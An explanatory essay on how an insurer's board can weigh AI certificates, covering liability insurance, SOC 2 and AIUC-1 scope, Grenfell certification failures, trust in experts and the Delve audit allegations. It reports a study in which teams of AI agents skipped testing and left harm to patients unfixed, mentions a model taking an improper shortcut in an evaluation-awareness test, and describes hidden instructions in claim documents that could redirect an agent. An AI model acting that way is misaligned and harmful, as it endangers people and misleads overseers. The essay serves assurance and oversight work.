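Weil's own remedy is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then act as the verifier, using its own specialists or hiring an evaluator. It would charge too little and lose money on claims if it underestimated a developer's risk, and lose the developer to a cheaper rival if it overestimated the risk. A hired evaluator would therefore answer to a client that wanted the truth, or at least an accurate price.

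UL itself began this way in 1894, as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers that needed to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down. American car insurers still fund crash-test ratings for a similar reason. Under Weil's proposal, government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers could pay. Neither task requires an expert view on whether a model is safe.

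Weil accepts that this works only for the "insurable layer" of reasonably likely harms. An insurer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about losses beyond that point. Weil would add public oversight and liability shared among developers for those risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

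The proposal needs insurers who are willing to sell the cover, but many have become less willing. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording in the United States and is unrelated to the standards body also known as ISO, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from a business's general liability policy (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

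According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to lose cover. AIG obtained permission for AI exclusions but said it had no current plans to use them.

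CSIS gives two reasons for the retreat that bear on Weil's proposal. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. They also fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because only a few customers have a fire in any given week, but customers who rely on the same model might well have the same failure at once.

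The exclusions are weaker evidence against mandatory insurance than they seem. Most of them concern general policies sold to ordinary businesses, whose prices didn't account for AI. Lyons compares them to the exclusions for hacking and data breaches some twenty years ago, after which insurers developed a large market in separate cyber policies. Something similar has begun for AI. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported in December that the cyber insurer Coalition was adding wording to confirm and expand its AI cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, already insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, which is almost exactly what Weil has in mind.

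John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions in insurance policies could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a commercial reason to want more of it.

The amount of cover available is a more serious problem. CSIS puts the limit on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. If Congress required several billion dollars of cover and nobody would sell it, either developers would have to stop work or Congress would have to back down. Weil argues that a developer unable to afford its premium ought to slow down, but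 it is hard to imagine Congress insisting on that if none of the leading developers could afford theirs.

These proposals are also somewhat circular, because Weil wants insurers to discipline verifiers, while CSIS wants government to license verifiers so that insurers will have information they can trust. Insurance and verification could develop together, as long as the insurer hires the evaluator or repeats some of its tests. If insurers merely accepted certificates that developers had bought, the original payment problem would remain. The history of cyber insurance is not very encouraging. By CSIS's account, insurers' security requirements shaped what companies did, but the market took about twenty years to mature and never developed a good way to verify that customers' controls worked.

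Even a well-run scheme for developers would do little for the company that bought the claims agent. A developer's insurer pays only for losses the developer is liable for, and developers' contracts keep those small. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the agent's underlying model caused millions of pounds of wrong payments, most of the loss would fall on the vendor or the company using the agent, so the developer's insurer would have had little reason to look for the fault.

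Insurance cover for the agent itself would be more informative. The company's directors could ask whether their own professional liability policy covers the agent's decisions. If the policy has a standard exclusion for all AI, they learn nothing about this agent, just as they would learn nothing from an assessor that passed everyone. A quote from an underwriter who had examined the agent would be evidence, up to the limit of the policy. The directors could also ask AIUC, which issues the AIUC-1 certificate and which CSIS lists among the early specialists in AI insurance, whether it or an insurer working with it would have to pay for this agent's mistakes. If so, AIUC had a reason to test the agent carefully before certifying it.

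## What a certificate covers and how it goes out of date

Even an honest assessor with nothing to gain examines one system at one time, while the insurer's board wants to know how the claims agent will work when its own staff use it next year. The more that changes between the assessment and that use, the less the board can rely on the certificate.

### Why certification suits an aircraft part

A turbine disc is the heavy wheel that holds the blades in a jet engine. The manufacturer makes every disc to the same drawing from the same alloy, so tests on a few discs are good evidence about the rest. Engineers know how discs fail, mostly through cracks that grow a little with each flight, and can calculate how many flights a disc should survive. Limits on the engine's speed and temperature keep the disc within the conditions engineers tested. The manufacturer can't switch to a cheaper alloy without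 approval, and an airline must retire a disc when it reaches its flight limit, even if it has no visible damage.

An AI agent has one of these advantages, since copies of a model are more alike than any two discs. But the developer may replace the model while the vendor's product keeps the same name. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail, and fraudsters search for inputs that will make it fail, which has no equivalent in metal fatigue. The agent also doesn't wear out gradually, so an inspector has no crack to measure, and an update can change its behaviour overnight.

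Certification can break down in aviation too when the aircraft changes. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's flight software so that it could push the nose down at much lower speeds than before. The FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements learned of this only after the first crash. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the group.

### The seven fields of a scope statement

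The scope statement identifies what the assessor examined. A good one for the claims agent might read like this:

- Object: the vendor's claims agent
- Version: release 3.2, with the model named and dated
- Configuration: reads claim forms, photographs and policies; connected to a test payment system with a £500 limit
- Permitted use: paying small home and car claims, and recommending decisions on larger ones to a trained handler
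- Risks tested: hidden instructions, harmful output, leaks of customer data
- Exclusions: subcontractors, and anything the customer connects
- Period: twelve months from 1 March 2026

Real scope statements can be much vaguer. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one. Zeltser warns buyers that a scope such as "the agent", with no tools, model versions or data flows listed, usually won't cover what they use. A certificate with a precise scope statement can also stop being useful, even while every entry in the statement remains true.

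Suppose the vendor adds a second agent that screens claims for fraud before the first one sees them. The certified agent hasn't changed, but an agent that nobody has assessed may now refuse a customer's claim. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, says companies with several agents typically start AIUC-1 certification with the riskiest. That order is sensible, but the vendor's other agents may have no certificate when the insurer buys the product.

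The *version* may refer only to the vendor's software, so release 3.2 can keep its number even if the developer replaces the underlying model. METR assessed three successive versions of Claude Mythos between June and November 2026, so a certificate issued in May for an agent built on that line could be three models behind by Christmas. The differences between versions can be large. In the small experiment on evaluation awareness, Claude Fable 5.2 took the improper shortcut far less often than the previous release. An equally large change for the worse would not have invalidated the certificate either. Erpenbach notes that a provider's routine update may not trigger a new review, because the buyer's formal process still refers to the original authorisation.

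A new tool or data source changes the *configuration*. The vendor might give the agent an email account so that it can ask customers for missing receipts. Somebody could then hide instructions to the agent in a reply. Or the agent might start taking repair prices from an online database, where an error would lead to a wrong payment. The vendor would probably announce either change as a new feature, and the insurer's staff would probably welcome it.

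The *permitted use* can change without anyone touching the software. Erpenbach describes decision-support tools that in practice make the decision, because people defer to the output and their sign-off becomes a formality. Suppose the insurer's handlers overturned 12% of the agent's recommendations on large claims in the first month and 1% in the sixth. If nobody has updated the agent, the most likely explanation is that the handlers have stopped reading the files. The assessor certified the agent on the assumption that handlers would check its recommendations, which they now barely do, and neither the vendor nor the assessor would have any way of noticing. A company can also start using a tool for a new purpose. In another of Erpenbach's examples, a model adopted to summarise documents ends up ranking or screening them, which carries different legal exposure.

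The names of the *risks tested* can mislead even when a certificate is new. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception among the harmful outputs that outside testers must look for. Most of these concern what an agent says. An assessor would need a different test to find out whether the agent refuses more claims from some neighbourhoods, though a director might assume that "bias" covers this. Risks also change. If fraudsters discover in June how to hide instructions in a photograph, a test from March is still accurate about the tricks known then, but it doesn't cover the new one.

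Readers tend to overlook *exclusions*. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report as approval of the whole system, even when the assessor never looked at some of its biggest risks. An exclusion can also come to cover more of the product without any change in its wording. If the scope leaves out subcontractors and the vendor moves its analysis of photographs of dented doors to a subcontractor, that analysis is no longer in scope.

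The *period* works differently from one document to another. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years from the date of issue. A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers the months in which the accountant tested the vendor's controls, and a Type 1 report covers a single date. A Type 2 report for the year to 30 September might reach the insurer in November. If, in October, the vendor had laid off the team that investigates wrong payments, the report would not show it. The vendor can cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which its own managers state that nothing important has changed since the period ended.

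### What a SOC 2 report leaves to other people

A SOC 2 report includes the vendor's own description of its system, and the accountant's opinion applies to the system as described. The description can treat a subcontractor in two ways. Under the *inclusive* method, it covers the subcontractor's controls and the accountant tests them. Under the *carve-out* method, it mentions the subcontractor's service but leaves out the subcontractor's controls. Vendors usually choose the carve-out method because the inclusive method needs the subcontractor's cooperation.

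The claims agent's vendor would probably carve out its cloud host and the developer of the frontier model. The insurer could then receive a clean report even though the auditor tested nothing at the company whose model makes the decisions. The vendor still has to state what it expects of these subcontractors, and it will usually have some control of its own, such as reading the cloud host's SOC 2 report every year. The host's report may also have carve-outs.

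The report also assumes that customers do certain things, which accountants call *complementary user entity controls*. For the claims agent, the vendor might assume that the insurer will:

- remove access for handlers who leave;
- approve the limit on automatic payments;
- review a daily list of unusual payments;
- report wrong payments to the vendor.

The accountant's conclusion may hold only if customers carry out the controls the report lists for them, and the accountant doesn't check whether any customer does. The vendor could produce a perfect list of unusual payments every morning, and the accountant could confirm it, while nobody at the insurer opened the file. The list of customer controls is one of the most useful parts of the report for the insurer because it describes work the insurer has to do itself.

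The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors of AI applications to check whether a SOC 2 report covered AI-specific risks and whether the cloud hosting had a separate security audit. The rules for the vendor's description of its system may soon change. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November that the AICPA was consulting on an update.

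### The insurer's documents on one page

The grid below shows which of the insurer's likely risks each of its four outside documents covers. It assumes that the SOC 2 report covers security and confidentiality, that the AIUC-1 certificate covers a single agent, and that AIUC tested what the agent says for bias. "Procedures" means that an assessor checked how the vendor manages the risk, and "behaviour" means that somebody tested the system for it. The grid leaves out the vendor's own questionnaire answers because no outsider vouches for them.

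| Risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | Model evaluation | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal policyholders' data from the vendor | Procedures | Procedures | Procedures | – | Carved-out subcontractors |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | – | – | Behaviour | Behaviour, model alone | Tricks the testers didn't know |
| Criminals use the model to plan a cyberattack | – | – | – | Behaviour | Attacks outside the test |
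| The developer replaces the model | Procedures | – | Behaviour, at the next retest | – | The weeks before the retest |
| The agent pays the wrong amount under this insurer's policies | Procedures | – | – | – | The error rate |
| The agent refuses more valid claims from some neighbourhoods | – | – | – | – | **All of it** |
| Handlers approve recommendations without reading them | – | – | – | – | **All of it** |
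| Agents working as a team leave a problem to one another | – | – | – | – | **All of it** |
| Many insurers' agents make the same mistake at once | – | – | – | – | **All of it** |

The insurer's certificates cover data theft the most, which companies worried about long before they bought AI agents, and claims handling the least, which is what the insurer bought this agent to do. Another certificate about the vendor's security would be the fourth entry in its row. The existing three may not provide three times as much evidence as one, because the assessors might all have interviewed the same security manager.

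### Why certificates for the parts do not add up

Suppose the vendor's product consists of four agents, each with a certificate that supports a failure rate of no more than 1%. If every claim passes through all four, up to 4% of claims could go wrong somewhere. The true figure could be higher because the agents affect one another. An assessor may have tested the repair-pricing agent with accurate descriptions of the damage, but in use it also receives mistaken descriptions from the agent that reads the photographs. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat an assessment of one component as enough to judge the whole.

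Working in a team can also change how a model behaves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

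Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 people. Even treating only 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, knowing that a missed case would be fatal.

Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight pieces, and eight coders, which could not message one another. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with software its teams wrote than with software it wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 points for the other two.

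The order changed when another task required recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how the model behaved on its own, or from how the same team behaved on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis task to look for an explanation. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned work. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have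 studied it in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. The explanation fitted the news task much less well.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority to fix any part of the system. Peer review among the agents and a group chat did not reliably help.

The researchers built these tasks to force a trade-off, used models from only one developer, and mostly tested agents that write software, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to claims handling. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already found the same pattern across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, but the two studies share several researchers and the same software tasks. Even so, the results are a good reason not to extend a certificate for one agent to a team that includes it.

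The insurer's assessors are organised rather like the eight coders. Each works on a separate part without contact with the others, and nobody is responsible for testing the whole.

### Certificates and fire tests at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A public inquiry examined how companies had tested, certified and sold the materials on the walls.

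The panels were Reynobond 55 PE, made by Arconic. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, had issued a certificate for them in January 2008. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the certificate supported the marketing of the panels in Britain until after the fire. Arconic sent a copy to Harley, the cladding contractor, in April 2014, specifically to support the use of the panels on the tower.

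Arconic sold the panels as flat sheets. A fabricator then cut them to be riveted to a wall, or folded them into "cassettes", shallow trays that hang from rails. The BBA certificate applied only to fabricated panels, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence of British or European fire tests on the sheets as they left the factory. Arconic's own tests from 2004 had shown that cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower, burned far worse than riveted panels. Arconic didn't give the BBA those results, and the certificate didn't distinguish between the two forms when it described how the panels performed in a fire. The Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from the market.

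Kingspan's K15 insulation, a small amount of which was in the tower, is a closer parallel to a software update. For years Kingspan sold K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, relying on a single 2005 fire test of a complete wall that included K15. The result applied only to walls built the same way. In 2006 Kingspan changed the product's composition and kept using the old test without disclosing the change. Walls containing the new version performed disastrously in later tests.

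The BBA certificate for K15 then helped the product get a second certificate, from LABC, the body that represents council building inspectors. LABC issued it after a council officer had assessed K15. According to a passage from the Inquiry's report posted on the local forum Hereford Voice, the officer remembered being told in a call that he could rely on the existence of the BBA certificate. He understood that he was not expected to check the basis for a certificate from a reliable third party, or to examine complex questions about fire testing.

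Much of what went wrong was dishonesty, which a better scope statement would not have prevented. But an architect who read that the BBA had seen fire tests only on riveted panels would have had an obvious reason to ask about cassettes. Like the fabricator, the vendor of the claims agent buys a product, in this case the developer's model, and turns it into something else. A director could ask whether the evaluator tested the model or the finished agent.

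### Ways of keeping a certificate current

Assessors traditionally keep a certificate current by returning to audit the vendor again. According to ISO, the rulebook for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers provides for surveillance, recertification and special audits. Surveillance visits normally happen once a year and, under the usual rule for management-system standards, take about a third as long as the first audit, which makes them fairly cheap. But they cover the vendor's procedures again, so they could miss a large drop in an agent's accuracy.

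AIUC-1 requires new technical tests every quarter. Schellman says the certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Quarterly tests can catch a faulty update sooner than yearly ones. Suppose an update makes the agent mishandle one extra claim in every hundred, and the insurer receives 300 claims a day. If the update arrives at a random time, the next yearly test will be six months away on average, and the agent will have made about 550 extra mistakes by then. With quarterly tests, the average delay is about six and a half weeks, and the agent will have made about 140.

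Those figures hold only if the test detects the problem, and general attack scenarios may not reveal that the agent has started to undervalue kitchens. The buyer also has to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Schellman estimates that the full assessment takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. A retest should take less time, since it repeats only the technical part. The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC will also include quarterly retests, but it is still in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

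Another approach is to reassess when something changes. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certifier AACI, requires an organisation to report changes that affect its certification during the certificate's three-year life. AACI then reviews them and decides what else is needed. Connecticut's pilot scheme for verifiers will have a similar rule for AI models.

Keeping a certificate current is difficult for AI because AI systems change so often. If the developer released a new model every ten weeks and each release triggered a full AIUC-1 assessment, the vendor would spend at least 40% of its time being assessed. A workable scheme would need quick automatic tests for small changes and a full assessment for large ones, and the vendor would have an incentive to call most changes small. The vendor might not even know that the developer had changed something. A-LIGN suggests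 that companies ask whether they can detect a material change by a supplier, and whether their contracts require the supplier to tell them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter default, in which an assessor's findings come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. For example, a certificate might be valid only while the agent runs on a named model with named tools. A vendor that switched models without saying so could not keep using the certificate, provided the buyer could see which model was running. Adding these conditions to a certificate takes almost no work, but vendors might resist them because their certificates would lapse often.

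Brundage and colleagues also want continuous automatic monitoring of the things that change fastest, such as a system's settings and how it responds to requests. Settings are easy to check, but checking decisions takes more work because somebody has to know the right answer. Suppose handlers redo 100 of the agent's claims every working day, or 500 a week. If the agent's normal error rate is 1%, they would expect to find about five errors a week. If the insurer investigated whenever they found 11 or more, it would have a false alarm roughly once every year and a half. It would also catch a rise in the error rate to 3% within the first week nearly nine times out of ten.

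At ten minutes a claim, those checks would occupy a little more than two full-time handlers. A smaller rise, to 1.5%, would still set off the alarm in only about one week in seven. A rise confined to an unusual type of claim could go unnoticed for much longer.

Testing the agent more often also won't reveal that handlers have stopped thinking about its recommendations. To catch this, Erpenbach proposes a periodic "functional continuity review" to establish what the system now does, who relies on it, and whether it still has the role the company approved. At the insurer, this would mostly take an afternoon of watching the handlers work.

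## What a board can check without questioning the assessor

The insurer's directors usually can't question the assessor, and few could judge a technical answer if they got one. They still have to decide how much to trust the assessor's certificate. Philosophers have long discussed this position, in which a non-expert has to rely on an expert.

### When relying on an expert is rational

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reasons to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has the evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment needed so many specialities that no single author could have vouched for all of it, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody knew the result. Hardwig thought that "rationality sometimes consists in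 refusing to think for oneself", because people who insisted on checking everything themselves would often end up with worse beliefs.

By this argument, a director can rely on an assessor without being lazy or careless, but needs some reason to think that the assessor has the evidence. A director might believe that the claims agent resists hidden instructions because the chief risk officer believes it. The risk officer relies on a document from the vendor, who has it because an assessor ran some tests. Each of them needs grounds for trusting the next, and the assessor must actually have run the tests. If it didn't, everyone in the chain could behave sensibly and still believe something for which nobody has evidence.

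Hardwig later wrote that trust in experts has to be at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, tried to show how far a novice can assess experts. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. All five apply to a certificate, though most are less useful there than when two experts argue in public.

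A novice who can't judge the experts' premises can still listen to their arguments, and may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman warns that this may only show who is the better debater. A certificate gives a board even less evidence, because it typically runs to a page or two and states a conclusion with no argument, and nobody is there to raise objections.

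*Agreement* among experts adds little evidence if they would all make the same mistake, so a vendor's four favourable documents may be little better than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed just as readily if the guru were wrong. Similarly, the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, SOC 2 report and questionnaire answers might all rest on the same written policies. With the invented error rates from the earlier Bayesian calculation, three independent assessors would all pass an inadequate agent about 3% of the time. If they shared one method and its blind spots, they would all pass it 30% of the time, the same rate as a single assessor.

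*Appraisal by other experts* includes degrees, licences and accreditation, but a person may hold an excellent credential for different work. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know about controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. An accreditor also appraises a firm, and may never have met the two employees who examined the vendor.

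A board can usually discover an assessor's *interests* easily, but nearly all assessors share one, a fee from the vendor. Goldman noticed that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the experts who might have corrected it have it too.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. AI certificates seldom contain a prediction that a customer can check, assessors don't generally publish how the systems they approved later performed, and AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025. A deployer can start its own record by writing down what each certificate led it to expect and comparing that with the agent's results six months later.

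### Questions the document can answer

The board can turn this kind of evidence into questions and sort them by where the answers can be found. A member of staff can answer the easiest ones in an afternoon using only the document. They would start by checking the scope field by field, and could answer several other questions if the document is a full report.

| Question | A bad answer | What the board should do |
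|---|---|---|
| Does the scope match the agent the insurer will use? | It names another version, or no version | Treat the document as evidence about the vendor in general |
| Who signed it? | The vendor, or nobody | Give it the weight of a sales claim |
| Does the description fit this vendor? | It could describe any software company | Ask for a second opinion on the report |
| Do the tests fit the controls? | The auditor mostly asked staff whether the controls worked | Ask the vendor for the underlying evidence |
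| Which controls did the auditor not test? | Those that matter most to the insurer | Regard them as unproven |
| Did the auditor find any exceptions? | None at all | Ask what the auditor found and the vendor then fixed |

Several of these checks come from the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in which experienced SOC 2 auditors complain about hurried competitors. They warn that a rushed examiner may take the client's word on matters that need proper testing. They also note that the word "compliance" never appears in SOC 2 examinations. A vendor that advertises itself as "SOC 2 compliant" may just be using the term loosely, as most of the industry does, but the buyer should ask to see the report.

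The last row of the table is only a weak warning, since a well-run vendor could have a year with no exceptions. A report with two or three small exceptions can still be more reassuring than one with none, because it shows that the auditor was looking for problems.

### Questions for public registers

The vendor's file is a poor place to look for answers to questions about the assessor. In the United States, state boards license and discipline accountants. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy's *Disciplinary and Enforcement Actions*, for example, is a public list of orders by year, searchable by name, with a warning that different people and firms may have similar names. An order against the firm that signed the vendor's report would be important, but finding none is much weaker evidence because a state board can act only on misconduct it knows about.

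Accounting firms also inspect one another. In a *peer review*, an accountant from outside the firm examines a sample of its work, normally every three years. According to the AICPA, the reviewer reads working papers and interviews staff, and must include SOC 2 engagements in the sample if the firm performs them. The firm then receives a pass, a pass with deficiency or a fail.

SOC2Auditors, an anonymous online guide for buyers, recommends reading a peer review result alongside the separate scope letter, which lists the kinds of engagement the reviewer sampled. A firm that passed on its pension fund work hasn't shown much about its SOC 2 work. Firms outside certain AICPA programmes may keep their results private, although a buyer can ask for a copy. Some firms have no result yet, and Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* explains that a firm's initial review is ordinarily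 due 18 months after it enrols, or should have enrolled. Until then, "enrolled in peer review" means only that the firm has joined.

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the equivalent step is to look up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory and check that the entry covers this standard, since many certifiers are accredited only for older ones. Staff should also record the date of each search, because credentials can be revoked. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, November 2026) reported the largest mass revocation in the history of the US body that oversees listed companies' auditors. PCAOB registration is unrelated to SOC 2, but a vendor might mention it anyway.

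If the assessor has no licence or accreditation for the work, the board should give the certificate no weight. If the assessor has failed a peer review, the board should look more closely at the deficiency. If the assessor is new, that isn't evidence against it, but the insurer will have to do more of its own checking.

### Questions that need somebody's help

A third group of questions can be answered only by the vendor, or by the assessor with the vendor's permission:

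- Did another assessor fail the agent, or stop work, before this one passed it?
- Which faults did the assessor find and the vendor repair?
- What has the vendor changed since the assessment?
- Did the assessor design its own tests, and did it see the evidence before it wrote its conclusions?
- How many people did the work, and how many hours did they spend?
- Will the assessor confirm that it issued this document?

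A short letter is enough for any of these, so the insurer doesn't need an interview. Even an assessor with strict duties of confidentiality might agree to confirm that a report is genuine. The vendor's answers deserve less trust than the assessor's because the vendor wants the sale. But the vendor is likely to be more careful in writing than on a sales call, because a false written answer would expose it to a claim for misrepresentation.

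A vendor may have good reasons to withhold some details. It may have promised its assessor not to share the test methods, and some details would help attackers. There are fewer good reasons for refusing to show a customer the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, since accountants write these reports for informed customers. If the vendor won't do that, the board should act as though the report didn't exist. If the vendor admits to an earlier failure, the board should ask for evidence that it was fixed and have somebody test the fix.

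### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Even with full cooperation, nobody can tell a board how the claims agent would behave if it never suspected a test, how often it would fall for a trick that nobody has invented yet, or how well it will work on the developer's next model. Nobody can say how many insurers' agents would make the same mistake on the same day either, because there is no public list of which insurers rely on which models.

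A confident answer to these questions is a bad sign. If a salesperson claims that certification proves the agent can't be tricked, the board should trust that vendor less on other matters too. If the vendor admits it doesn't know, the board can then consider how much it could lose. For example, if the agent can pay out no more than £20,000 a day in total without a person's approval, the insurer at least knows that a new trick could cost it no more than that on the first day.

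### What happened at Delve

A 2026 dispute over the startup Delve gives some idea of which questions work in practice. Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023. It sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and for certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard. Its customers included well-known AI companies, and investors valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

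In December 2025, an anonymous sender told several hundred Delve customers by email that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports open to the public. The sender also claimed that the reports were fraudulent. In March, a pseudonymous writer who worked for one of those customers published a long analysis of the leaked files.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions itself and that a small group of audit firms signed them without doing the work. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its system. If the allegations are true, the chain in Hardwig's argument was clearly broken, because the auditors had no evidence to pass on.

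Of those reports, 259 were Type 2, the kind that covers a period of testing. All 259 contained the conclusion that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. None of the companies had lost a customer or significantly changed its key staff during the period.

Delve denies the allegations. It says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it doesn't issue reports, and that independent licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. It also argues that some overlap is normal, because most software of this kind gives customers a fixed set of controls taken from published standards. It describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit.

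In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He also accused Delve's anonymous accuser of buying its product under false pretences to steal data, and of taking screenshots out of context. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched audit work, and offered free repeat audits. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. One of the accused audit firms has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

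Delve's point about standard controls reasonably explains identical lists of controls. It explains identical test results much less well, and it hardly explains a repeated typing mistake in an auditor's conclusion. The leaked documents were drafts, so auditors could have rewritten them before signing. However, DeepDelver compared drafts with some of the final reports that customers had published and found no difference in the text apart from a digital signature. If somebody stole the files, that would be a serious matter for Delve, but it wouldn't change their contents.

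### Which checks would have worked

A buyer with one report could not have seen the duplication. The buyer would have read that a small software company had no security incidents for three months, which would not have seemed suspicious. If 95% of such companies get through three months without an incident, the chance that 259 unrelated companies would all do so is 0.95 to the power of 259, or about one in 600,000. If the figure is 99%, the chance rises to 7%, so the lack of incidents alone doesn't prove copying. DeepDelver accepts this and relies more on the missing word.

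Even professional reviewers can miss duplication if they look at only one file. In new guidance issued in May, after the allegations, the AICPA warned accountants who carry out peer reviews that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where reviewers see signs of higher risk, such as audits finished implausibly fast, they may need to compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. If a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the engagements fail to meet professional standards.

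Before the leak, outsiders could already compare the "trust pages" where many companies list their security measures. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver claims to have examined 322 of these pages from Delve's customers and found the same set of controls on 321. A buyer could have compared ten of them in about an hour, but the result would have fitted Delve's innocent explanation as well as the incriminating one.

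A buyer who read a single report closely might also have noticed that the auditor gave a poor reason for not testing whether the company carried cyber insurance. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the reason was that there had been no cyber incidents, but an auditor can check for insurance at any time by asking to see the policy. In another case, DeepDelver writes, a company's description of its system claimed that the examination covered all five SOC 2 categories, while the tests listed later in the same report covered only security.

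The best evidence about buyers is DeepDelver's account of their own employer, which obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. Many large customers accepted the report without reading it. Others asked for the company's latest risk assessment and the report of its penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into a system. The company had run only an automated scan, couldn't answer most of the questions honestly, and lost several sales while it tried to catch up. The buyers who asked had no access to the auditor and didn't need to suspect fraud.

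The same episode shows how questionnaires can mislead. Delve's software filled in about 70% of the answers to one by drawing on the company's policies, which described measures the company had never taken. DeepDelver admits that the company sent the answers anyway. A risk officer who compared the questionnaire with the policies would have found that they matched.

Spot checks are a more systematic version of what the careful buyers did. After the allegations, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advised companies to pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and make sure that current evidence exists for each. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same evidence. This is a good way to expose a vendor that has made up most of its answers, but it can easily miss one that has forgotten something. DeepDelver alleges that more than half the measures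 on the employer's trust page were missing. If exactly half were, a buyer who checked five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one measure in twenty were missing, ten checks would find a gap only 40% of the time.

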